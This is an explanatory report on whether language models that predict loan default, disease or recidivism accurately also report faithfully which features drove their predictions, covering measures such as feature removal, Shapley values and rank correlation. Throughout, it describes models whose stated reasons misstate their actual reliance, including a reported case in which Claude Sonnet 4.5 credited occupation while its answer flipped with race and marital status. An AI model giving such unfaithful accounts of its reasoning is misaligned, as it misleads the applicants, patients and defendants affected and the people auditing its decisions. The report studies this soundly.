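# Accuracy and faithful reasoning in language models that score credit, health and recidivism cases

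## The question, the data and the terms

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text. Because it accepts almost any question put in words, it can also take a description of a loan applicant, a patient or a defendant and predict whether the person will default, has diabetes or will commit another crime. If asked, it will then list the facts that mattered most. Whether the prediction is right and whether the list matches what drove it are separate questions. This report examines whether models that predict better also report more truthfully what drove their predictions.

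Take an invented loan applicant, written as a row of features.

| Age | Monthly income | Late payments, past two years | Existing debt | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | $2,400 | 3 | $9,000 | Rents |

A language model predicts that a loan applicant will default. A loan officer asks for the main reason, and the model gives low income. The officer doubles the income to $4,800, leaves the rest of the row unchanged and runs the case again. The model still predicts default, and the prediction changes only when she sets the late payments to zero. Two years later, the real applicant has defaulted, as the model predicted.

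The prediction was correct, so this applicant counts as a success when measuring *accuracy*, the share of cases in which the model's prediction matches the recorded outcome. A *stated factor* is a feature that the model's output identifies as important, in this case income. Stated factors may be given as a ranking, a direction of effect (higher income, lower risk) or a written explanation. *Reliance* is the degree to which the predictions change when a feature is changed or removed. The officer measured it with *counterfactuals*, copies of the case that differ in one or a few features, and found that the model relied on late payments but not on income, at least between $2,400 and $4,800. *Faithfulness* is agreement between stated factors and reliance, whether or not the predictions are correct. The explanation is not faithful, because it cites income. *Plausibility* is how sensible an explanation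 sounds to someone who knows the field. This explanation is plausible, because any banker would accept low income as a reason to expect default.

### Why plausible and faithful need separate names

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly conflated these last two properties, often without saying which one they were testing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) offers a definition that suits the loan example well. It defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing about the prediction, regardless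 of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

Reading an explanation therefore cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one, so human ratings of an explanation's quality measure its plausibility. They also warn against using the correct answers to score explanations, because wrong predictions have causes too and a test of faithfulness has to work equally well on them.

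One of their thought experiments involves an explanation system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would carry no information about how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by a model's users are therefore poor evidence that its explanations are faithful.

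Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a perfectly faithful explanation would probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies. They asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular models and kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

*Local* faithfulness concerns one decision, and *global* faithfulness concerns the pattern over many. The officer's test was local. Three late payments may have been enough for the model to reject this applicant at any income, while its decision on someone with a clean record might depend entirely on income. A model could therefore give a wrong reason in this case and still rank the features correctly for the bank's customers as a whole, or the reverse. A ranking that is right on average is of little use to a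 rejected applicant, who may be legally entitled to a reason.

Real cases look much like the invented one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profile of a White, never-married woman in an executive job and asked whether she earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The model answered yes and called her occupation the dominant factor. When the profile changed to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, the model answered no. Race and marital status changed together, so the test does not show which one affected the answer, but the model's explanation for its first answer mentioned neither.

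### How a table row becomes a prompt

A language model works on text, so the table row must first be converted to text, a step called serialization. The simplest method lists each column name with its value, as in "Feature A: 1.2, Feature B: 3.4", the example in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026). *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods, one of which writes each feature as a short sentence, so a person in a census table becomes "The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594." A yes-or-no question follows, in this case whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The researchers get the prediction by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No".

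Other studies present cases differently. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (STaDS; Li, Xu and Li, 2025), which removes features to test the importance a model says they have, put many rows into a single prompt. It coded categories as whole numbers, supplied a glossary, gave the model a professional role such as bank credit risk analyst, and asked for one number per row. Mayne and colleagues instead sorted numerical features into bands such as "prediabetic glucose levels" and described each case in a short prose passage. Such choices limit what a test can detect. For example, a rise in glucose that stays within its band doesn't change the prompt, so the test can't show whether the model would have responded to it.

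A *zero-shot* prompt contains no labeled examples, so the model has only the instruction, the case and what it learned in training. A *few-shot* prompt adds some cases with their outcomes. Hegselmann and colleagues instead use "few-shot" for fine-tuning, in which the labeled examples are used to adjust the model itself and do not appear in the prompt. Examples in the prompt usually help. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding them raised the best accuracy reached by any model on 14 of 15 datasets, including German Credit, where it rose from 66.0% to 88.9%. On the other dataset, COMPAS, it fell from 81.6% to 71.6%.

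### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a small number of public tabular datasets. The sizes below are for the versions Li and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Outcome to predict | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | Checking account status, loan amount and duration, credit history |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | Serious late payment within two years | Monthly income, debt ratio, past late payments |
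| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Serious late payment by holders of a home-equity credit line | Age of credit accounts, past delinquencies, share of credit in use |
| Pima Diabetes | 768 | 8 | Diabetes | Glucose, body mass index, insulin, number of pregnancies |
| Framingham Heart | 3,658 | 15 | Coronary heart disease within ten years | Age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol |
| Breast Cancer recurrence | 277 | 9 | Return of the cancer after treatment | Tumor size, degree of malignancy, lymph nodes involved |
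| COMPAS | 6,172 | 25 | New offense within two years | Age, number of prior offenses, degree of the charge, race |

German Credit is the oldest of the lending tables and has known defects. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, dates the loans to 1973–1975 and lists 700 good and 300 bad credits, with the bad ones deliberately overrepresented. It also says that the widely used older version has severe errors in the coding of its features. If "no checking account" is miscoded, for example, a model could reason sensibly from a false premise. The predictors listed in RDocumentation's *GermanCredit* include whether the applicant has a telephone and whether the applicant is a foreign worker.

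Accuracy alone is a crude measure of a lender's interests. For the same table, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, users should count mistaking a bad risk for a good one as five times as costly as the opposite error. Two models with equal accuracy could therefore cost a bank very different amounts.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) note in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* that judges and parole officers use the tool widely and that it is notorious for bias against African Americans. They use only six features from the COMPAS table and nine from German Credit, so two papers that report results on "COMPAS" may have given their models quite different information.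 The name "heart disease" can also be confusing, because Mayne and colleagues use it for a dataset with 13 features, such as the type of chest pain, that is not the Framingham table.

The share of each outcome matters a lot when judging accuracy on the medical tables. In the breast cancer data, about 70% of patients had no recurrence, so a program that answers "no recurrence" for everybody is right about 70% of the time. Mayne and colleagues report that Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested, similarly gives the same answer almost every time. It scored 75.3% on breast cancer, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 72.2% and GPT-5.2 at 71.6%. On a bank marketing table, where repeating one answer did not help, it scored 24.4%. A model that gives everyone the same answer relies on no feature, so an explanation that credits its prediction to tumor size is unfaithful even if the model's accuracy is high.

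Another weakness of public tables is that the models may have trained on their contents. Among more than 145,000 explanations, Mayne and colleagues found four from Gemini 3 Pro that identified the diabetes questions as coming from the Pima dataset. A model can draw on a dataset without mentioning it, so this count is a lower limit, and some of the accuracy on these tables may come from memorized data rather than judgment about the case.

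### Four combinations

Li and colleagues sort models into four types by whether they are accurate and whether they are faithful. Suppose a bank tests four models on 100 old loans, half of which ended in default.

- Accurate and faithful: Model A gets 85 loans right and ranks late payments first. When the bank deletes that column, the predictions change more than they do for any other column.
- Accurate and unfaithful: Model B gets the same 85 right, and its predictions follow late payments in just the same way, but it ranks income first. The model in the opening case belongs here.
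- Inaccurate and faithful: Model C predicts default for everyone who rents. It names housing as the deciding factor, which is true, and it gets 50 loans right, no better than a coin.
- Inaccurate and unfaithful: Model D also goes by housing and also gets 50 right, and it puts its decisions down to income.

A and B make identical predictions, so further checks against repayment records would not distinguish them. A single comparison of their stated factors with the factors they rely on is enough to tell them apart.

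Model C is inaccurate but faithful. Li and colleagues describe this type as one whose reasoning "aligns with true decision factors", meaning the factors that determine the model's prediction, though a reader could take them to be the factors that determine who repays. Housing determines what Model C predicts in this example, which is enough for faithfulness even though housing does not determine who repays. Whether a model relies on the *right* features is a separate question that does bear on accuracy.

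### Comparing two rankings

Measuring global faithfulness requires two rankings of the features, one by their stated importance in the model's output and one by their actual importance to the model. A researcher can get the second by *feature removal*, which means deleting one column from every case, running the model again and measuring what changes. Li and colleagues call this procedure Leave-Any-Out (LAO) and rank the features by how much the model's performance drops without them. Here are two such rankings for a four-feature loan table.

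| Feature | Stated rank | Feature-removal rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Existing debt | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A *rank correlation* compresses the comparison into a number from -1, for opposite orders, to 1, for the same order. Spearman's version, the one meant throughout unless another is named, adds up the squared differences and applies the formula

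ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m × (m² − 1)),

where m is the number of features. The squares add up to 6 and m is 4, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The score that Li and colleagues call *Self-Faith* is this correlation between a model's stated ranking and its feature-removal ranking.

With four features, a ρ of 0.4 means very little. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 score 0.4 or higher against any fixed ranking, so a model that shuffled the names at random would do this well more than a third of the time. Longer lists are harder to match by luck. The measure also treats all positions alike. Swapping the top two features lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, although a borrower would care far more about the first mistake.

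Besides feature removal, reliance can be measured with a *Shapley value*, often abbreviated SHAP after a popular method for computing it. This is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features can be added. It divides the credit among features that work together, whose effects might not show up when a single column is deleted.

Another way to test explanations is to measure how well they help an observer predict the model's answers. The observer sees one case with the model's answer and predicts the model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) of Mayne and colleagues is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove. If an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the error rate falls from 30% to 20%,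 and the NSG is one third. The NSG does not depend on the recorded outcome, because the observer has to predict the model's answer whether or not it is correct.

### What is known about use, and which models the studies tested

Li and colleagues begin by stating that language models increasingly serve as surrogate professionals in tasks such as medical triage and financial risk assessment. They cite general works, such as surveys of language models and a paper on medical education, which are thin support for a claim about what banks and clinics do. Their own evidence, like that of Liu and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues, comes from benchmarks, which are test sets with known answers. Courts use the COMPAS tool, but it is not a language model, so their use of it is not evidence that they use language models.

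Of the four studies, the one by Hegselmann and colleagues used data closest to what a working system would handle. They gave a model de-identified claims from a US health insurer and had it predict which patients over 70 would die, which would need surgery and which would go to hospital. This study too used past records, and no patient's care depended on it. None of the four studies observed a lender, hospital or court scoring live cases with a language model. They can show how such a system would probably behave, but not how many people already face one.

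The models tested have changed considerably over the period. Hegselmann and colleagues worked mainly with T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and also tried GPT-3. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Without examples, it put nearly every German Credit applicant in the "good" class and was right about half the time, which implies that the test set had about as many bad credits as good ones. By 2025 Li and colleagues were testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini alongside small open models. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, some as recent as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran the commercial ones in January 2026. Extending their figures to later models would be a guess.

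Even at that level, accuracy was modest. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy that Mayne and colleagues measured over the six tables with recorded outcomes, at 67.5%. Larger models were not always more accurate. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 49.5%, while the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 52.6%.

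## What follows from accuracy as a matter of logic

Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well its statements match what drives those predictions. The two measures share only the predictions, so either can change while the other stays the same.

Model A from the lending example gets 85 of 100 old loans right. Suppose its feature-removal ranking is late payments, existing debt, income, age. When asked for its ranking, the model could give any of the 24 possible orders of these four features without changing a single prediction. Its accuracy would be 85% in every case, but the rank correlation between the stated and measured rankings would range from -1 to 1. The correlation would be positive for eleven orders, negative for eleven and zero for two. An accuracy of 85%, or even 100%, therefore gives no reason to prefer one order to another.

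If the bank discovers that clerks entered ten repaid loans as defaults, correcting the records changes the model's accuracy without changing the model. Its explanations match its behavior exactly as well as before.

Accuracy and faithfulness are harder to separate when researchers measure reliance by lost accuracy, as Li and colleagues do, rather than by changed predictions. Model C, which rejects every renter and is right half the time, relies on housing alone. If the bank deletes the housing column and the model falls back on one answer for everybody, it is still right half the time. Its accuracy does not drop, so housing looks irrelevant, and the model gets no credit for truthfully stating that housing decided its answers. A study that measures reliance this way could find accurate models more faithful partly because the measure works better on them.

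The shuffling argument shows only that accuracy does not entail faithfulness. Two things can be correlated without one entailing the other, as shoe size and height are. A language model's predictions and statements come from the same network, which learned from the same text, and they are not shuffled at random. Accuracy could therefore be a useful sign of faithfulness if there is some reason for the two to occur together.

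### The argument for a link

Li and colleagues supply most of such a reason when they describe human expertise. Experts, in their account, justify decisions by pointing to the relevant features of a case, and those justifications reflect the criteria the experts really used. Novices more often give superficial reasons or make them up afterwards. Applied to language models, the argument has three premises:

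1. Certain factors govern the outcome.
2. A model that predicts the outcome accurately must rely on those factors.
3. A model that has learned those factors will also name them when asked.

If all of this were true, an accurate model would be faithful, meaning that the factors it named would be the factors it relied on. The statistician Breiman (2001) supported the first half of this argument, concluding that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the process behind the data, and that weak accuracy can lead to questionable conclusions.

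Li and colleagues nevertheless report models that were accurate and globally unfaithful, so at least one premise must be false for those models. If accurate models rely on unexpected features, better knowledge of the field will not make their explanations true. If they rely on the right features but name others, the problem is in how they report their reasoning.

### Whether the features in the table govern the outcome

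Two loan applicants with identical rows in a table can have different outcomes a year later because one of them falls ill and no column records the illness. Li and colleagues' claim that each row holds all the information required to determine its outcome is therefore too strong for loans.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes between problems with and without noise. In a problem without noise, the inputs determine the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can come with different outcomes, as is clearly the case in lending, medical prognosis and recidivism.

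Recidivism poses a further difficulty because the data measure future crime imperfectly, through arrests or convictions, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. If police arrest people in some groups more often than their offending would warrant, the pattern of policing affects both the recorded outcome and the count of prior convictions that a model would use to predict it.

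The weaker premise that some features in the table are statistically associated with the outcome still holds. But many features usually are, and they overlap, so a model can reach the same accuracy in several ways.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Many different models can have about the same minimum error rate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. Other authors call it predictive multiplicity. His simplest example is choosing five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and typically many of them give an error within 1% of the best, each with a different list of important variables. Breiman also found the effect in neural networks. He trained a small one 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct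 solutions with about equal test error.

In an invented example, a bank has a table of 100 old loans with two yes-or-no features, which have the same value for 80 of the borrowers.

| Late payments | High debt | Loans | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No | No | 40 | 5 | 35 |

One model predicts default for everyone with late payments and doesn't use debt. It classifies 35 + 5 + 5 + 35 = 80 loans correctly. A second model predicts default for everyone with high debt and doesn't use late payments, and a third predicts default when either feature is present. Both also classify 80 loans correctly, which is the most that any model limited to these two columns can get right on these loans.

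Fisher and colleagues provide a way to put numbers on the difference. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

model reliance = (expected error with the feature scrambled) / (expected error with the feature intact).

Scrambling a feature means giving each case the feature's value from another case drawn at random, which destroys the feature's connection to the outcome but keeps its overall distribution. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the model's error. In the loan table, scrambling late payments raises the first model's error from 20% to 50%, a ratio of 2.5.

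| The model predicts default if the borrower has | Accuracy | Reliance on late payments | Reliance on high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 80% | 2.5 | 1 |
| High debt | 80% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Either one | 80% | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Suppose that all three models, which are equally accurate, output the explanation that late payments were the main factor. The explanation is faithful for the model that uses only late payments, false for the one that uses only debt, and half right for the one that uses both. The choice of model also affects borrowers, because the model that uses only late payments rejects a borrower with late payments and little debt, while the one that uses only debt accepts the same borrower.

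Overlap between features also affects how much reliance a researcher measures. Fisher and colleagues propose a second, conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that agree on the other features. It measures how far a model depends on information that only this feature carries. For the model that uses late payments alone, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.6, because much about late payments can be predicted from a borrower's debt. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and asking a model what "mattered" does not specify which one is meant.

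Breiman found the same pattern in a medical table of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features. He used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it identified features 12 and 17 as important. The forest misclassified 14.3% of patients with either feature alone and did no better with both. The two features were highly correlated, and either could replace the other. An earlier team had repeated its selection of important features on 500 resampled versions of the data, and none of the four features it originally selected appeared in more than 60% of the repeat selections. Breiman attributed this to one of the two correlated features dropping out whenever the other entered a model.

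### How far accuracy narrows the choice

Fisher and colleagues measured the limits of multiplicity on real data. They built models to predict the COMPAS violent recidivism scores of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Because the models predicted scores and not reoffending, the study is about what COMPAS might rely on. They computed the lowest and highest reliance among all models in a flexible class whose error was within about 10% of a reference model's.

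Scrambling race and sex together multiplied the error of nearly optimal models by 1.00 to 1.56, depending on the model, so some did not depend on those two features at all while others did. For age, number of prior offenses and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61, so every nearly optimal model depended heavily on those three features as a group.

This partly confirms the premise that accurate models must rely on certain factors. If a model from this class predicted the score well, its accuracy alone would disprove a claim that it ignored age, record and charge. Its accuracy would not help to check a claim that it ignored race and sex, which is the claim a court would most want to check. The ranges apply to the class of models that Fisher and colleagues searched, and a language model may fall outside it.

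Near-optimal models are also easy to produce in large numbers. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment in which researchers generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regression models from 7,214 COMPAS records with six yes-or-no features. Logistic regression is a standard formula that weights each feature and adds up the results. The researchers particularly wanted to study the importance of race across many good models instead of relying on one.

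### Two features against 137

In the best-known case from criminal justice, Dressel and Farid found that a simple linear formula with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which has 137 (*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, 2018). The two features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). GCN (2018), a trade publication for government technology staff, put the formula's accuracy at 67%.

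Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants averaged 62% accuracy and COMPAS, a commercial product, 65%. A two-line formula, COMPAS and the participants scored within five percentage points of one another. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told which method produced which, let alone what each had relied on.

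The comparison shows that a system can reach this level of accuracy without the other 135 features, so reaching it is no evidence that a system uses them. COMPAS is proprietary, and most of its score may come down to age and criminal record too, so we can't be certain that it and the formula rely on different things. Equally accurate models can also make very different decisions. Two models that each classify 65% of defendants correctly can disagree on as many as 70% of them if they never make a mistake on the same person.

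Two models that agree on nearly every defendant may still use different features, as Rudin (2018) explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most recidivism models, she writes, depend explicitly on age and criminal history but not on race. Because race is correlated with both in her datasets, a rule that cites race could reproduce a model's predictions fairly well and still misdescribe what the model computes.

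Accuracy depends only on a model's answers to the cases on file, whereas reliance concerns how its answers would change if a case were different. Suppose that late payments and high debt always occurred together in the bank's records. A model that uses only late payments and a model that uses only debt would then give the same answer for every loan on file. They would differ only on edited copies, such as those the loan officer made when she doubled an applicant's income. Even a large test set contains no such copies unless someone makes them.

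### Accuracy without any features

A program that prints "good" for every applicant in German Credit is right 70% of the time, and a constant answer does equally well on the breast cancer table. The program relies on no feature, so all the features tie at zero in the feature-removal ranking and Self-Faith has no meaningful value.

The same program would score 20 points lower, at 50%, on a sample with equal numbers of good and bad credits. An accuracy figure therefore means little until one subtracts the score of a constant answer.

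Barring luck or a memorized dataset, a model can beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer only if its predictions vary with at least one feature that carries information about the outcome. Higher accuracy therefore shows that the model uses something in the row, but not which features it uses. An accuracy of 72% on German Credit is only two points above what a model would score by ignoring the row entirely and always giving the most common answer.

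Breiman's hepatitis data illustrate why the margin matters. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced the error to 17.4%, and the random forest to 12.3%. Features 7 and 11 appeared most important in the regression, but a regression with only those two had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman suggested that the regression missed the important features because it extracted so little information from the data.

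That supports a link between accuracy and sound information, although the evidence comes from one small table. Breiman learned which features the forest used by scrambling them and counting the errors. This is a different kind of information from a model's own statements about its reasons, which a forest cannot produce.

### A case in which accuracy fixes reliance

In some problems, a model must use certain features to be accurate. One example is MONK-1, an artificial problem that researchers have long used to test learning programs. It describes imaginary robots by six features: head shape, body shape, whether the robot smiles, what it holds, jacket color and whether it wears a tie. There are 432 possible robots. A robot belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red, which is true of exactly half of them.

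The best score a model can reach over all 432 robots depends on what it ignores.

| Features the model ignores | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| All six | 50% |
| Head shape, or body shape | 75% |
| Jacket color | 83.3% |
| Smile, held object and tie | 100% |

Any model that scores above 83.3% must therefore use head shape, body shape and jacket color. Perfect accuracy fully determines which features a model relies on and how, because there is only one way to classify all 432 robots correctly. Any two perfect models respond identically to every possible change in a robot's features, and neither responds to the smile, the held object or the tie.

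The inference works because the features determine the outcome without noise, no feature can stand in for another, and the test covers every combination. Without the last condition, the conclusion fails. If every robot in the test with a red jacket also wore a tie, and no other robot did, a model could score 100% by looking at ties. Rudin's remark that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise fits the robot example. None of the lending, medical or recidivism tables comes close to meeting the three conditions.

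Even on MONK-1, perfect accuracy does not determine what a language model says about its reasoning. A model that classified all 432 robots correctly could still list the six features in any of 720 orders, or say that it had classified the robots by the smile. Its accuracy would prove the claim about the smile false, which accuracy cannot do for a similar claim by a loan model, but would not prevent the model from making it.

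### Whether a model names what it has learned

The remaining premise is that a model which has learned the right factors will name them. This premise is somewhat plausible, because language models learn from textbooks, guidelines and news reports, many of which state that high glucose indicates diabetes. A model could draw on those passages both when it predicts diabetes for a patient with high glucose and when it lists glucose as the main factor. Using the same source for both would make accurate predictions and faithful statements tend to occur together, especially in zero-shot prompts, which give the model no solved cases to learn from.

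But two outputs can share a source without being connected. When a researcher asks for a ranking of the features, the model produces new text, and nothing in the procedure requires that text to reflect the computation behind the earlier predictions. A model could write a reasonable list of credit-risk factors before scoring any applicants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings a model states may not perfectly reflect what it has learned about the features' importance.

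Knowledge of the field can even make a model's explanation less faithful. Suppose the model that predicts default from high debt alone has also learned from general text that lenders care most about late payments, and cites late payments when asked to explain a prediction. That explanation is sensible as a statement about lending but wrong as a description of the model. A model with less knowledge of lending that simply cited debt would have been faithful. Naming the factors that truly govern an outcome is faithful only if the model also relies on those factors, and multiplicity means that an accurate model need not.

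### Accuracy as evidence

The argument for a link thus fails as a proof, but parts of it remain plausible enough that accuracy might still count as evidence. How much it counts for depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the evidence turns up when a claim is true with how often it turns up when the claim is false. In this case,

likelihood ratio = P(accurate, given faithful) / P(accurate, given unfaithful).

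Both properties come in degrees, so one has to draw a line first, for example at 80% accuracy and a Self-Faith of 0.7. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the evidence in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 models are faithful, and that 65% of the faithful models and 50% of the unfaithful ones are accurate. The likelihood ratio is then 65/50 = 1.3. If a bank picks one of the 100 models at random, the probability that it is faithful is 40%, so the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. If the bank then learns that the model is accurate, the odds rise to 0.67 × 1.3 = 0.87, or a probability of about 46%.

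Counting the models gives the same result. Of the 40 faithful models, 26 are accurate, and so are 30 of the 60 unfaithful ones. So 26 of the 56 accurate models, or 46%, are faithful. Learning that the model is accurate raises the bank's estimate that it is faithful by six points, but the model is still more likely to be unfaithful. If it had been inaccurate, the probability that it was faithful would have fallen to 14 in 44, or 32%.

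| Likelihood ratio | Probability that an accurate model is faithful, starting from 40% |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.3 | 46% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 13.5 | 90% |

The ratio would be large where there are few ways to be accurate and the model's statements draw on the same knowledge as its predictions. It would be larger for a table with little noise and few overlapping features, and for a model that scores far above what it would get by always giving the same answer. It would also be larger under a lenient standard of faithfulness, such as requiring the model to name one of the three most important features rather than rank all the features correctly.

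Correlated features, lopsided outcomes and memorized datasets all push the ratio toward 1. Correlated features allow accurate models to rely on different things, and lopsided outcomes let a constant answer count as accurate. The ratio also depends on which models the bank is comparing. If it has already discarded every model below 80% accuracy, all the remaining candidates are accurate, faithful or not, so learning that one of them is accurate doesn't help the bank tell whether it is faithful.

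The ratio could also be below 1, and accuracy would then be evidence against faithfulness. Breiman thought that accurate prediction generally requires complicated models, and a short list of factors describes a complicated model badly. A crude model that rejects every renter is easy to describe truthfully in one line. Rudin disagrees that accuracy requires complexity, at least for tables like these. She writes that very simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when outcomes are noisy. If she is right, an accurate model could be simple enough to describe in a few words, but a language model, which nobody designed to be simple, may still make its predictions in a complicated way.

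Accuracy on several tables would be stronger evidence than accuracy on one, though less so when the results are not independent. Five results with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would multiply to 3.7 and raise the probability from 40% to 71% if they were independent among faithful models and among unfaithful ones. Results from the same model usually are not, because whatever makes it accurate on one lending table probably helps on the next. A direct test of reliance can provide as much evidence in one step. Suppose that the bank alters the feature a model names first and checks whether the predictions change as they should, and that 80% of faithful models pass but only 20% of unfaithful ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a single pass raises the probability from 40% to 73%.

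## Removing features to test stated importance

Li and colleagues address the question most directly, measuring both accuracy and Self-Faith for nine language models on 15 datasets. Self-Faith compares a model's stated ranking of the features with its feature-removal ranking. They posted the work as a preprint on November 7, 2025. As of February 2026, its public record showed only that version and named no journal or conference, so the results may not have been peer reviewed.

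The researchers studied what they call understanding, which they divide into following the instructions, predicting correctly, and using the factors one claims to use. They tested nine models. Two were commercial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and seven were open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Seven of the datasets are the lending, medical and recidivism tables described earlier. The rest include census incomes, car ratings, votes in the US Congress, iris flower measurements and the MONK robot problems.

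### From prompt to removal score

For the breast cancer table, the model has to act as a clinical oncologist and predict whether each patient's cancer will return, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The prompt includes the share of each outcome and a glossary of the codes, in which a tumor size of 0 means 0–4 mm and 11 means 55–59 mm. It then lists one patient per line in the form "Row 1: age=2, menopause=2, tumor-size=0", ending in "class=?". The model has to return its predictions in the same order, without code or explanation. In the few-shot version, 80% of the rows are labeled examples and the model predicts the other 20%.

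Some models failed at the prediction task. In Li and colleagues' sample answers to the few-shot prompt, DeepSeek-Llama 8B returned "1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10", although only 0 and 1 were allowed. Gemma 1B answered 0 for everybody, and Gemma 4B answered 1 for everybody. The researchers used another language model to extract predictions from untidy answers before scoring them.

The stated ranking comes from a separate prompt, which repeats the role and glossary but includes the outcome in each row. The model must rank all the features by their importance "for predicting the target variable". This is a question about breast cancer, so a model could answer it well without reporting anything about its own predictions. GPT-4.1-mini listed tumor size first, followed by breast quadrant and degree of malignancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro also listed tumor size first, but put lymph nodes and radiation therapy next.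 Gemma 1B listed menopause once, then alternated between breast quadrant and breast side (left or right).

For the feature-removal ranking, Li and colleagues run the predictions again without each column in turn, so nine features take one run on the full table and nine on reduced ones. The removal score of feature *j* is

Δⱼ = performance on the full table − performance without feature *j*,

where performance is accuracy or a similar measure. The researchers note that one could also delete groups of features together, to catch effects that depend on a combination.

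Suppose that a model classifies 80% of a bank's old loans correctly and that the bank deletes five columns in turn.

| Feature deleted | Accuracy without it | Removal score | Removal rank | Stated rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 68% | 12 points | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Existing debt | 75% | 5 points | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Housing | 78% | 2 points | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Income | 79% | 1 point | 4 | 1 | 9 |
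| Age | 81% | −1 point | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so Self-Faith is 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.2. Income accounts for more than half of that sum because the model ranked it first, even though removing it barely reduced accuracy. Removing age made the model slightly more accurate, so age has a negative score and ranks last in measured importance.

Ranks don't show how large the effects are. Late payments would still rank first if removing them caused a drop of six points instead of twelve. Li and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the removal scores, which is about 0.05 in this example. A large value means a few features matter much more than the others. On the census table, the standard deviation was 0.24 for DeepSeek-Llama 8B and 0.00 for Llama 3 8B. The removal ranking for Llama 3 8B therefore orders features whose scores barely differ.

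Another measure is the share of a table's features that the model's list includes. On the census table, Qwen3 8B's list included 44% of the features, while the lists from both commercial models included all of them.

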